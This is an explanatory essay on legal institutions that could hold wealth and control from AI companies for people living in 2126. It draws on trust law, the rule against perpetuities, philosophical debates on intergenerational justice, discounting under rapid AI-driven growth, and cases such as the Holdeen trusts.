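# Institutions for holding AI wealth and control on behalf of future generations

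## What it means to hold wealth or control for people not yet born

An institution for future generations is a legal arrangement through which people alive today set aside property or power for people not yet born. Trusts and charitable endowments have served distant beneficiaries for centuries. More recently, governments have built investment funds that save part of their oil and mineral income, and some have created public offices to represent later generations in lawmaking. Advanced AI may give a few companies, investors and governments a very large share of the world's wealth and much of the power to decide how people use AI. Trusts, foundations, public funds and government offices might hold part of that wealth or power for future people, who will live with the results but have no say in them now.

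In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new fund for public purposes, subject to stockholder approval. The German market report *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) valued the company at about $1.66 trillion at the close of trading on December 4, so 5 percent was worth roughly $83 billion. Anthropic's fund has no duty to people of any particular period. But suppose a shareholder placed the same amount of stock in a body that had to serve the people living in 2126, almost all of whom are not yet born.

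The shareholder in this case is the founder, whom lawyers call the settlor. If the body is a trust, a trustee takes over the shares and must use them for a beneficiary (the people of 2126) or for a purpose the founder has written down. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) set out the standard international description of a trust in a 1985 treaty, and explains it in its *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026). Under Article 2, the assets form a separate fund and are not part of the trustee's own estate. Title is in the name of the trustee or of someone acting for the trustee. The trustee has the power and the duty to manage the assets on the founder's terms, and is accountable for how it does this.

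Common-law countries such as England and the United States usually describe this as split ownership. The trustee is the legal owner, while the beneficiaries have "equitable" ownership, an enforceable right to the benefit. Civil-law countries traditionally hold that each person has one indivisible estate, which made the split hard for them to recognize. The treaty therefore requires only that the fund be separate from the trustee's own property. This separation keeps a bankrupt trustee's personal creditors from taking the 2126 shares.

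A share normally carries both economic rights, which entitle its owner to part of the company's dividends and the proceeds of its sale, and control rights, which let its owner help choose directors and vote on major decisions or block them. Companies can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes two examples. Class N stock has the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A stock but, with minor exceptions, no votes. Class T stock, which belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors but has no economic rights. The founder of the 2126 body therefore needs to decide first which rights it should hold. For example, $83 billion of Class N stock would make the body very rich but give it almost no say in the company.

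### Five legal forms

A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes using these trusts to hold businesses, which keeps decisions away from people who would profit directly from higher earnings. A foundation has its own assets and a fixed purpose but no owners. It is a legal person, so it can hold title to its assets without a trustee.

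A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a government. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, stresses the laws that set how money enters such funds and when and why it may be withdrawn. A public office for future people, such as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, typically has no investments. Such offices can advise and investigate, and some can challenge or delay a decision.

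| Form | Who owns the assets | Who can enforce the purpose | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The trustee holds title; the beneficiaries have the right to benefit | The beneficiaries, through a court | Whoever the founder's terms name, or a court; in some countries, all the beneficiaries acting together |
| Purpose trust | The trustee | An enforcer whom the founder or a court appoints | The parties to the trust; in Delaware, normally only with every serving enforcer's consent |
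| Foundation | The foundation itself | Its board, and usually a state supervisor or attorney general | The board, within the limits of its charter and often with official approval |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government | The legislature, auditors and voters | The legislature, or the voters where a constitution protects the fund |
| Public office for future people | Nobody; the office has powers instead of assets | The officeholder, with whatever help from the courts the law provides | The legislature |

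These arrangements are typical, but national laws differ considerably. The last column matters most over a century. A new parliamentary majority can usually abolish an office or redirect a fund by ordinary law, whereas changing a private trust may require the agreement of several unelected people.

### Beneficiaries who cannot complain

The people of 2126 appear in the table only as beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, and even there a court has to find a living person to represent them. They cannot monitor the trustee, sue, vote or consent to a change of plan, so others have to do these things for them.

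According to HCCH, trusts began in England around the 12th century as a way to manage property for people who could not do it themselves, such as knights fighting abroad and friars whose order forbade them to own anything. A knight who came home could ask what had happened to his land, but people not yet born cannot check on a trustee. If a trustee loses shares in 2040 that were meant for people in 2126, those people will learn of it decades later, when the trustee is probably dead and there may be nothing left to recover.

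Most living people already have little power over companies. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains why Anthropic set up its own trust, the company pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain over their terms, but the general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge the company for the harm it causes. Living members of the public can still vote for politicians who regulate the company, campaign against it or, if they have savings, buy a share, but future people can do none of these things.

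Delaware law addresses part of the problem by allowing a trust to exist for a purpose, without any identifiable beneficiary. Under the statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, the founder can name an "enforcer" with the right to hold the trustee to that purpose. The Court of Chancery can appoint an enforcer if there is none or the last one can no longer serve. The enforcer normally has a fiduciary duty to act loyally for the purpose and not for private gain.

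The enforcer can therefore go to court, but may not do so. By default, anyone who wants the court to appoint or remove an enforcer must have an interest in the trust's purpose beyond that of the general public. It is hard to see who alive today has such an interest in the welfare of people in 2126. The founder may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. If that person is lazy or too friendly with the trustee, the people of 2126 may have nobody to act for them.

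### Filling, guarding, spending and changing the rules

Work on behalf of future people divides into four steps, and an institution can do well at one and fail at another.

A founder can give shares to the institution, a company can commit them, and a government can buy them or take them as a tax. How much the institution receives may depend largely on later consent. In Anthropic's plan, the stockholders have to approve the first 5 percent. The board may then add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, but growth alone does not oblige it to.

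Guarding means protecting against anything that could go wrong while the institution holds the assets. One danger is expropriation, in which a fund loses its assets to a government, a court, thieves or its own managers. Another is value drift, in which an institution gradually departs from its founder's purpose. Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, Anthropic had not yet disclosed the fund's detailed governance arrangements. A sole owner can ordinarily rewrite such a company's rules, so this structure would be a poor safeguard for a duty lasting a hundred years.

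Ordinary investment loss is also a risk. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell 36 percent, from a high of $115.10 on their first day of trading, November 19, to a low of $73.85 six days later, before recovering to new records. A prudent trustee with a century-long duty would want to sell most of its shares and diversify. But selling voting shares gives up the votes, so a body that wants both safety and influence cannot simply diversify.

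A spending rule sets how much a fund may pay out each year. A permanent fund spends from its returns and keeps its capital, while a wasting fund sells off its assets over a set period. Spending on medical research or disaster prevention in the 2030s might help people in 2126 more than leaving them a larger balance would.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a fund is saving patiently or has just not got around to spending. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the developer of ChatGPT, had interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants that year came to about $41 million, or 0.025 percent of that sum. But the foundation received its present stake in a restructuring that same year, so the ratio is weak evidence of its long-run intentions.

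An institution's rules are hard to protect and update because living people always hold the power to amend them. If amendment is easy, they can redirect the money to themselves, but if it is nearly impossible, the institution has to follow instructions written for a world that no longer exists. A founder in 1926 could not have written sensible rules about computers or antibiotics, and the world may change more between 2026 and 2126 than it did in the century before. The extreme case of this rigidity is lock-in, where an institution or set of values cannot be changed for a very long time. Anthropic calls its own trust an experiment and, for that reason, lets sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders alter it without the trustees' consent.

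### Why AI raises the question now

The wealth involved is already large. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that Anthropic was the first developer of the most advanced AI models to sell shares to the public, and that the sale placed it among the 15 most valuable listed companies. OpenAI, which is still private, raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Together the two companies are worth about $2.9 trillion. For comparison, all the world's sovereign wealth funds hold $15.2 trillion in assets, according to George's Reuters report on a November 2026 study by the accounting firm PwC.

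Ownership of Anthropic is fairly concentrated. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists seven co-founders, each with about 3.2 percent of the Class A shares after the listing. At the December 4 price, each stake is worth around $30 billion. The founders have more control than their stakes suggest, because a special share with no economic rights gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, though not on the directors whom the trust elects.

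*Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the OpenAI foundation's stake in the company at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent. Those figures match the stakes set at the 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI's fundraising since then has probably diluted both. Much of the new money came from other large companies. Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank in February alone. State investors also put roughly $66 billion into AI and digitization in 2025, according to PwC figures that George reports.

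These valuations are bets on future profits. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made a net loss of $23.3 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*. The shares might be worth very little, or they might bring a windfall, meaning profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them. If they do bring a windfall, and if inequality keeps growing once machines can do all the work, as some forecasters expect, who owns shares in the 2020s could shape who is rich in 2126. Owners may also find it easier to promise part of a windfall while it is uncertain than to give it up once they have it.

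### Money, votes and decisions that cannot be undone

Suppose the 2126 body gets its shares. It could be keeping any of three things for future people, and they call for different institutions.

Money is the simplest asset to hold for future generations. It can be moved out of AI companies, which protects future people if those companies fail, and almost any form in the table can hold it, though a public office cannot. Votes in a company are valuable only while that company matters. Control of a majority of a leading AI developer's board would bring great power in 2027 but might be worth nothing by 2060 if rivals had overtaken the firm.

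The last is a say over decisions that nobody can undo. A company might release an AI model that anyone can copy and that later proves dangerous. A government might give AI systems an authority that it cannot take back. Votes in a company give some influence over such decisions by that company, and Anthropic expects its trust to focus mainly on long-range issues like these, for example whether managers have good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks. But a shareholder in one company has no vote over what a competitor or an army does. To influence those decisions, future people would need a representative in government or an agreement between governments, and $83 billion in shares would provide neither.

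Wealth and control also differ in timing. A trustee who guards money well can keep it until its beneficiaries are born. A representative with a say over an irreversible decision has to use it before the decision takes effect, possibly within the next few years, and has to guess what people in 2126 would have wanted.

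## Whether anything is owed to future people if AI makes them richer

A founder who gives $83 billion to the people of 2126 withholds it from people alive now, some of whom are hungry or ill. The gift therefore needs a justification. The usual one has four premises:

1. Future people count morally.
2. What people do now settles much of what future people will inherit.
3. An institution can carry a share of present wealth or power to them.
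4. That share will do more good later than it would do now.

AI makes the last premise the hardest to defend. If the people of 2126 turn out to be enormously rich, the founder will have given them money that could have helped poor people today.

### Claims of people who do not exist yet

Some philosophers hold that future people cannot have rights because they do not exist yet. The standard reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, is that people born in 2100 will have rights once they are alive, and an act today can damage the interests those rights will protect. Someone who buries a bomb with a timer set for 2100 does wrong, even though none of the victims has been born.

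Part of the dispute is over what a right is. Under the "will theory", a person has a right only if they can demand or waive its enforcement, which nobody can do before birth. Under the "interest theory", it is enough that the right protects one of the person's interests. Babies cannot demand or waive anything, yet most people think they have rights, so the interest theory looks like the better guide here.

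The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised a harder difficulty, the non-identity problem. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if the parents had conceived a few months later, a different child would exist. Large policies change who is born because they affect who meets whom and when they have children. The European Commission found that the Erasmus student exchange program may have led to more than a million births, most of which probably would not have happened otherwise.

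Suppose a government uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. A century later, the country contains different people from those who would have lived there under conservation. Their lives are worth living, but worse than the lives those other people would have had. Yet they cannot say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Likewise, if different people would be alive in 2126 depending on whether the founder spends or saves the $83 billion, spending it makes no particular person in 2126 poorer.

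Parfit thought that how well future people's lives go still matters morally, even when our choices determine who those people will be. He imagined having to choose between funding two medical programs. One tests pregnant women for a rare condition and treats the fetus. The other tests women before they conceive and advises carriers to wait at least two months while a treatment clears the condition, so that they have a different, healthy child. If both programs prevent the same number of cases, it seems not to matter which one is funded, although only the pregnancy program makes any particular child better off. Parfit called this the No-Difference View. His last paper on the problem, *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (Parfit 2017), proposes a "Wide Dual Principle", which weighs the sum of benefits together with how well each person's life goes.

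Other philosophers redefine harm. On their "threshold" view, one person harms another by causing them to live below a minimum to which everyone is entitled, whether or not they could have had a better life. This explains why the people of the depleted country are harmed, if they fall below the minimum. It gives the founder much less reason to save, because if AI makes everyone in 2126 rich, they will all be above any plausible material minimum even if the founder saves nothing. On the No-Difference View, a gift to rich people is still a benefit, but the case for saving then depends on how large the benefit is.

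### What the living control

Living people have power over later generations, but that does not mean people in the 2020s determine what people in 2126 will have, because any of the several generations in between might spend the inheritance.

AI could make starting wealth matter more. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that extra capital has tended to earn lower returns and push up wages because it needs workers to use it, and a worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. This limits how far the owners of capital can pull ahead of workers. They argue that once machines can do all the work, capital no longer needs workers, so nearly all income goes to owners and family fortunes last until someone squanders them. Eventually, almost everything would belong to those who were richest at the transition and kept saving, or to their heirs.

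The essay makes no claim about when this will happen, and it assumes that people will keep owning the capital. One reader commented that AIs would probably end up owning it, because they would understand new kinds of capital better than human investors do. If so, a human institution might also lose its share.

Whether an institution can preserve a share until 2126 is mostly a question about law and history. A separate objection, that the dead should not rule the living, is one of principle, and a democratic version of it applies to governments. The economist Stephen Marglin held in 1963 that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. A generation earlier, Arthur Pigou called government the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its citizens. Marglin's view still allows a government to save for future generations if its present citizens care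 about their descendants and vote to do so.

### How much justice requires people to save

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the first systematic account of what one generation owes the next. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing which generation they belong to. They must choose a savings rule that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Rawls called this rule the just savings principle.

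Rawls's just savings principle divides history into two stages. In the accumulation stage, people must save enough for their successors to establish just institutions. Once those institutions are secure, society enters a steady state. Justice then no longer requires extra saving, but people must maintain the institutions and leave at least the equivalent of what they received. Brandstedt (2021), in *The Just Savings Principle*, notes that the generations must also share the burden fairly.

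Rawls wanted to avoid the huge sacrifices that maximizing the sum of everyone's welfare can require. The sacrifices can be huge because there may be a vast number of future people, and investment can turn a small sacrifice now into a large gain later. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, giving future welfare equal weight would oblige people to save more than two thirds of their income. According to Mogensen's *The good news about just saving*, Arrow thought this would be an unacceptable strain on the present generation.

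On Rawls's view, a rich country on the verge of an AI boom has no duty to save money for people in 2126, and saving more might wrong the living poor. Gosseries's *Theories of intergenerational justice* sorts theories by whether they forbid, allow or require saving. Some egalitarians forbid it because they think each generation should pass on exactly as much as it received. For Rawls, the country must still keep its institutions just, and AI could make that harder. People in 2126 may benefit more from courts and elections that nobody can safely ignore than from a large portfolio.

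Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, thought future people should inherit the opportunity to live a good life as they conceive it. According to the course outline *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, he first rejected the idea that they only need to be able to satisfy their wants. People might learn to be content with plastic trees and electronic birdsong, and Barry thought something terrible would have happened to them if they did. He also rejected handing down the means to live a good life as people today conceive it, since future people should form their own conception. Tremmel (2013) quotes him as saying that the range of opportunities open to successive generations "should not be narrowed".

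Wealth alone may not meet Barry's standard, because people a thousand times richer than their ancestors would have most opportunities in abundance but could still lack wild places or any part in public life. Barry also argued that future people cannot be held responsible for the physical conditions they inherit. But he thought they should bear the consequences if they choose to let their population grow.

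### What a dollar is worth to richer people

Economists compare present and future benefits with a discount rate. The standard way to set it is the Ramsey formula, which grew out of Frank Ramsey's work on optimal saving in the 1920s:

r = δ + ηg

Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, explains the parts:

- r is the discount rate on consumption. It is also the yearly return that a saved dollar has to earn to do as much good later as it would do if someone consumed it now.
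- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the amount by which well-being counts for less each year merely because it comes later.
- η (eta) measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With η = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much good from an extra dollar. With η = 2, they get a quarter as much.
- g is the yearly growth in average consumption per person.

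Small differences in r have very large effects over a century. In the debate over climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern used 1.4 percent and William Nordhaus used 5 percent. A dollar's worth of consumption in 100 years is worth about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and less than 1 cent at Nordhaus's. Most of the 3.6-point gap between the rates comes from ηg, the term for growing wealth. Only 0.9 points come from δ, although people often describe the disagreement as one about whether future welfare counts.

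The rate of pure time preference, δ, is still worth debating. Those who set it at zero say that a headache is equally bad whatever the year. They also argue that if Sarah would be slightly happier living in the next century than in this one, and nobody else would be affected, it is plainly better that she live later. A positive δ can imply the reverse. Defenders of a positive rate reply that people may favor their own generation as they favor their own children, and they cite Arrow's argument that a zero rate would require crushing levels of saving. But permission to favor one's own children does not make other children's pain less bad. It is more natural to set δ at or near zero and separately limit how much anyone must sacrifice.

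The choice of δ makes little difference if the future is rich. The table sets δ to zero and shows the effect of growth alone over 50 years.

| Growth per year | Consumption after 50 years | Value of an extra dollar, η = 1 | Value of an extra dollar, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 2.7 times today's | About 37 cents | About 14 cents |
| 15% | About 1,080 times today's | About 1/1,080 of a dollar | About 1/1,170,000 of a dollar |

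A δ of 1 percent would reduce each of these values by about 40 percent. Growth of 15 percent reduces them by 99.9 percent even at η = 1, and η may well be higher. Greaves surveys studies that infer an η between 2 and 4 from the insurance people buy, and about 2 from a questionnaire on inequality.

A fund would invest its dollar. With η = 1, a return of 15 percent a year would exactly cancel growth of 15 percent, since the fund would deliver 1,080 dollars, each worth 1/1,080 as much. With η = 2, the fund would have to earn about 32 percent a year to break even. Trammell and Patel expect returns well above 5 percent under full automation, so investing now to give later might still be worthwhile, but the return needed to break even rises with growth.

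Nobody knows whether growth will come near 15 percent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios that start from the world economy's historical growth trend of 2.07 percent a year. In one, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds only about 0.12 percentage points a year for a decade. In another, growth rises to 18 percent by 2045. A third draws on a forecast of 30 percent or more by the end of this decade. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, which is between these extremes.

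The dispute is partly about bottlenecks, the tasks that machines cannot do and that hold back everything else. People's preference for things made by other people could create such bottlenecks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that this alone is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the preference would have to be very strong and cover very many tasks.

The figure of 1/1,080 also comes from applying a simple formula far beyond anything people have experienced. Economists usually hold η constant because this simplifies the mathematics. Tarsney argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that over long horizons discount rates are at best a poor proxy for what matters morally. But the direction of the result does not depend on the exact number. If people in 2076 are hundreds of times richer than people today, giving them money is a poor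 way to do good. Fast growth therefore seriously weakens the case for a fund whose only purpose is to transfer money to the average future person.

### People and goods that growth misses

Even if AI makes people much richer on average, some may still be poor. The standard model leaves this out by treating everyone alive at a given time as equally rich, a simplification that Greaves calls far from innocuous. Suppose someone in 2076 has only today's average income while everyone else is 1,080 times richer. With η = 1 and δ = 0, an extra dollar does that person as much good as it would do an average person now.

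Many people could be in that position. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold around 1 percent of the publicly traded stock owned by US households, while the richest 1 percent hold 54 percent. Poor countries have usually caught up by importing equipment and making better use of their workers. If machines replace workers, poor countries can no longer catch up this way, and countries' relative incomes may stay roughly where their initial capital sets them.

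By 2076, a society 1,080 times richer than today's could give every member today's average income with less than 0.1 percent of its total income, assuming a constant population. It would hardly need the founder's $83 billion to help its poor. But it might choose not to help them, or owners might move their capital abroad to escape the tax needed to fund that help. People whom growth leaves out would therefore benefit more from a secure legal claim on later income than from a sum saved today.

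Such a claim would also protect future people's relative share, which is the part of the total that they own or receive. Relative share differs from absolute wealth, which is what a person can buy, and from power, which is the ability to influence decisions. The three can move in different directions. Someone whose income rises twentyfold while the average rises 1,080-fold becomes rich by today's standards, but their share of total income falls by a factor of 54.

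It is controversial whether large gaps in ownership matter when nobody is poor. A philosopher who cares only that everyone has enough will see no injustice in them, and cutting the incomes of the rich just for equality seems pointless if nobody gains. But people judge their lives partly by comparison with those around them. When wealth is very unequal, the rich can also buy political influence. That is a good reason to care about such gaps, though it hardly shows that each generation should receive an equal share.

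People's relative share of income matters most directly for goods whose supply growth cannot increase. If everyone spends a fixed part of their income on beachfront land and average income rises 1,080-fold, the price of the land also rises 1,080-fold. Someone whose income rose only twentyfold can then afford less land than before. Greaves describes a similar effect for environmental goods. When material wealth grows while nature deteriorates, an improvement to the environment may be worth more in the future than now, so the right discount rate for it can be negative.

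An institution could therefore do more good by holding wild land or rights to other scarce things than by holding cash. This exception is limited for now, since natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise toward 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, though perhaps not for a long time.

Growth might also fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the next 50 years bring a 45 percent chance of 15 percent annual growth, a 45 percent chance of 2 percent annual growth, and a 10 percent chance of a collapse that leaves people half as rich as today. With η = 1 and δ = 0, a dollar that arrives in 50 years in every case has an expected value of about 37 cents today. More than half of that value comes from the collapse, and almost none comes from the 15 percent case. Saving for people who will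 probably be rich can therefore make sense as insurance against a collapse.

AI shares would be bad insurance, however. They pay most in the boom, when people need the money least, and might be worthless in a collapse. A fund meant as insurance should hold assets that would survive a collapse, such as food stores, medicines or spare parts for power grids. The fund would also have to survive, even though the collapse might bring down the courts that enforce its rules.

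### A rich generation with no vote

Suppose that in 2126 everyone receives a monthly payment worth 1,000 times today's average income, and the payments have arrived on time for fifty years. Nobody is hungry, and most diseases have a cure. But a few old trusts and companies own all the machines and land and run the government. Nobody else has a vote or any property that produces income.

Trammell and Patel mention a milder arrangement, in which the state owns all capital and citizens receive cash. They would still make political decisions but none about production, whereas people in 2126 can no longer make either kind.

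If payments from the owners of AI make future people rich, the Ramsey formula implies that they need almost nothing from the 2020s. But money would not fix the owners' power over them. The owners could lower the payments or attach conditions to them. They could also decide what gets built and which risks to take with everyone's lives, and nobody else could refuse.

The same people might instead have half as much money, along with a vote and shares in the companies. At η = 1, halving their income removes only about a tenth of the welfare they gained when it rose to 1,000 times today's level. Most people would probably make that trade. Anyone who would make it values power over their own circumstances quite highly, even when everyone is rich.

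Even if power is only a means, the vote matters because people who depend on the owners' goodwill cannot make sure that the payments continue. Barry also counted taking part in social and political life among the vital interests that everyone must be able to satisfy. On that standard, the people of 2126 fall below the minimum despite their wealth, even if the payments never stop, and whoever put them there has harmed them in the threshold sense. The threshold reply to the non-identity problem therefore gives the founder a strong reason not to leave future people powerless, even though it gives little reason to save money for them if they will be rich.

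It is less clear what the founder should do about it. A trust that holds votes for the people of 2126 could keep those votes out of a few private hands, but if its trustees answer to nobody, the trust becomes one more owner the people cannot remove. To give those people power, the trust would eventually have to let them choose its trustees, change its rules or take over the votes.

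## How trust law lets a fund outlast its founder

The founder of the 2126 body and its first trustees will die long before most of its beneficiaries are born. Under trust law, the founder's instructions stay attached to the property, whoever manages it. The founder signs a deed that names the first trustees, states the trust's purpose and sets out how to replace a trustee who dies or resigns. Each new trustee takes title to the shares subject to the same duties. If the deed provides no successor, a court can appoint one. If a trustee sells the shares, the duties apply to the proceeds.

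These duties can last for centuries, but at any given moment a living person has to enforce them.

### Who can take the trustee to court

The living beneficiaries of a family trust can sue, and a court can appoint a guardian to represent those not yet born. The parties to *Parker v. Parker* (1960), an American dispute over a will, included "the Unborn Children of Cheshire J. Parker". A guardian normally serves for one lawsuit, so unborn people get a representative only after somebody else has gone to court.

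A charitable trust serves the public, and a public authority usually enforces it. In England this is mainly the Charity Commission, and in the United States it is each state's attorney general. A non-charitable purpose trust can have a private enforcer instead.

Attorneys general answer to living voters, whose interests may differ from those of a trust's beneficiaries. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school for poor children, controls the Hershey chocolate company. When the trustees tried to sell the company, Pennsylvania's attorney general asked a court to stop them because the town of Hershey might lose jobs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Dangerous Precedent for Donors*, an opinion piece, objects that the trustees were only trying to get as much money as possible for the children. Trustees who wanted to sell AI shares to protect people in 2126 could face the same opposition from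 an attorney general whose voters work for the company.

### The rule against perpetuities

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the late 17th century to limit how far one generation could control the property of later ones. A future interest in property vests when a known person has a right to the property and no condition remains to be met. Under the traditional rule, a future interest is void unless it is certain, when the gift takes effect, that the interest will vest (if it ever does) no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive at that time. Courts extend this period by the length of a pregnancy where necessary.

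The official notes to Britain's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* give an example of a valid gift. Suppose X dies and leaves property to the first of A's children to reach 21. The gift is valid because A cannot have more children after death, so any child who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of A's death.

Now suppose X leaves the property to the first of A's children to become a doctor, and none of them is a doctor yet. A might have another child after X's death and die when that child is two. That child might qualify at 30, which is 28 years after A's death. Because this could happen, the whole gift is void from the start, even if one of A's older children would have qualified the next year.

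A private gift of shares "to the people alive on January 1, 2126" would also fail the traditional rule, because nobody alive in 2026 is certain to live until 2105, 21 years before that date. Lawyers can lengthen the period by tying it to the lives of a large group, such as all of Queen Victoria's living descendants, and ending the trust 21 years after the last of them dies.

Legislatures have since loosened the rule. In 1964 Britain allowed founders to choose a fixed period of up to 80 years. It also let courts wait and see whether a gift vested in time, which would save the gift to the future doctor if a child qualified soon enough. The 2009 Act set the period at 125 years, so an English trust created in December 2026 could run until 2151.

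Many American states go further and allow private trusts to last for 1,000 years or forever. Lawyers call these dynasty trusts because they typically benefit the founder's descendants. *From Here to Eternity* (2011) traces their popularity to a tax that Congress introduced in 1986 on gifts that skip a generation. Wisconsin, South Dakota and Idaho already allowed perpetual trusts, but few people had wanted one. The new tax exempted a limited sum per donor, and money placed in a trust under that exemption could stay free of the tax for as long as the trust lasted, so donors had a reason to make their trusts last as long as possible.

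A private fund set up as a dynasty trust can now legally last until 2126 and beyond. But these trusts do nothing for future people outside the founder's family. If machines eventually do all the work and income goes to the owners of capital, dynasty trusts could help a few families stay richer than everyone else for centuries.

### Charities can last forever but cannot always save

Charitable trusts have long been allowed to last indefinitely. Property can also pass from one charity to another at any future date, as long as it serves charity throughout. In *Duggan v. Slocum* (1899), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, therefore upheld a will that let trustees save a fund's income for ten years or more before spending it on charity.

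The exception does not cover a later gift to private people. An Oxford University Press textbook chapter describes a charitable gift that was to return to the founder's heirs if the charity failed. The return gift was void because it might have taken effect hundreds of years later.

Governments can also remove the exception. After independence, many American states banned charitable trusts. According to Gift Planning History's *The 1000-Year History of Charitable Trusts* (2022), one reason was that the English statute behind them gave the Church of England power to supervise trustees.

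Separate rules limit accumulation, the practice of adding a fund's income to its capital instead of paying it out. These rules began with Peter Thellusson, whose will directed trustees to accumulate the income from his large estate so that no descendant living at his death could enjoy any of it. His family challenged the will in *Thellusson v Woodford* and lost. Critics feared that fortunes built this way could threaten the nation's economic independence or even the power of the Crown. Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800, which limited accumulation to one of four periods, such as the founder's lifetime or the 21 years after the founder's death.

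The 2009 Act abolished the limits on how long new English private trusts may save their income, so they may now do so for up to 125 years, when they must end. A charity may last forever, but the Act normally requires it to start spending its income after 21 years. This requirement does not apply where a court or the Charity Commission itself sets the terms.

This limit would matter less for AI shares than for bonds or rented land. A share that rises in price without paying a dividend produces no income, so the gain usually counts as capital, which the trustees may keep.

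### Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, believed that governments should live on investment income instead of taxes. Beginning in 1936 he created a series of trusts to prove that this could work. One of them, from 1945, was to pay part of its income to the American Unitarians and save the rest for the state of Pennsylvania until 2444. Its deed, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Trust of Holdeen* (1979) quotes, set the Unitarians' share with a simple formula:

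share of income paid out = years since July 1944 ÷ 500

The Unitarians would receive 0.2 percent of the income after one year and 20 percent after a century. At a steady return of 4 percent a year, each dollar in the trust would grow about 19,000-fold by 2444. Other trusts were to last longer, including two from 1936 whose terms appear in *Holdeen v. Ratterree*. They would pay a rising share to Hartwick College in New York State and save the rest until 2936.

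In 1961 the *New York Times* reported that Hartwick's trust could ultimately "shatter the nation's financial structure". The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The magic of compound interest?* (2011), replied that the economy might grow as fast as the trust, in which case the trust would be enormous in dollars but still a modest part of the economy.

In Holdeen's first major legal fight, the federal government argued that the 1945 trust was void and that he therefore still owed tax on its income. In *Holdeen v. Ratterree* (1961), the Second Circuit held that the trust was a valid charity. His deed gave the Unitarians any income that the law did not let the trustees save, so the trust could survive even if its plan for saving was unlawful.

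In 1979 Pennsylvania's highest court agreed with a lower court that Holdeen's plans to accumulate income for 500 to 1,000 years had been void from the beginning. The court asked whether the saving was reasonable given the trusts' purposes and circumstances. It had used the same test in 1964, when it refused to let another charitable trust accumulate income for 400 years, calling this "charitably purposeless". By one estimate, Holdeen's original gifts and the saved income had together reached more than $12 million. The trusts continued, but the saved income went to the Unitarians, who would also receive all future income.

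Nobody in the 1979 case defended saving for the full term. The trustees wanted only to scale back the scheme. Pennsylvania, which was supposed to wait until 2444, asked for the income already saved. The citizens of 2444 had no separate lawyer, and the officials who might have spoken for them had reason to prefer money they could use themselves.

The result has benefited living people. Hartwick receives about $450,000 a year from Holdeen money, according to Now I Know's *Franklin's Interest*. The money also pays for a program in India, which has more than thirty local partners according to UU World, the Unitarians' magazine. One partner has helped free people from bonded labor.

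The decision does not rule out saving for a century. Benjamin Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia lasted the 200 years he had planned. But a court applying the Pennsylvania test would ask how the delay was meant to benefit charity, and Holdeen's wish to test an economic theory was a weak justification.

### Cy-près and the Buck Trust

A charity that lasts for centuries may outlive the problem it was meant to solve. Courts deal with this through cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". In the usual American version, a court can redirect a charitable gift if its original purpose is or becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal, and if the donor wanted to support charity more generally. According to the survey *Cy Pres Doctrine*, some states also let courts act when the purpose has become wasteful.

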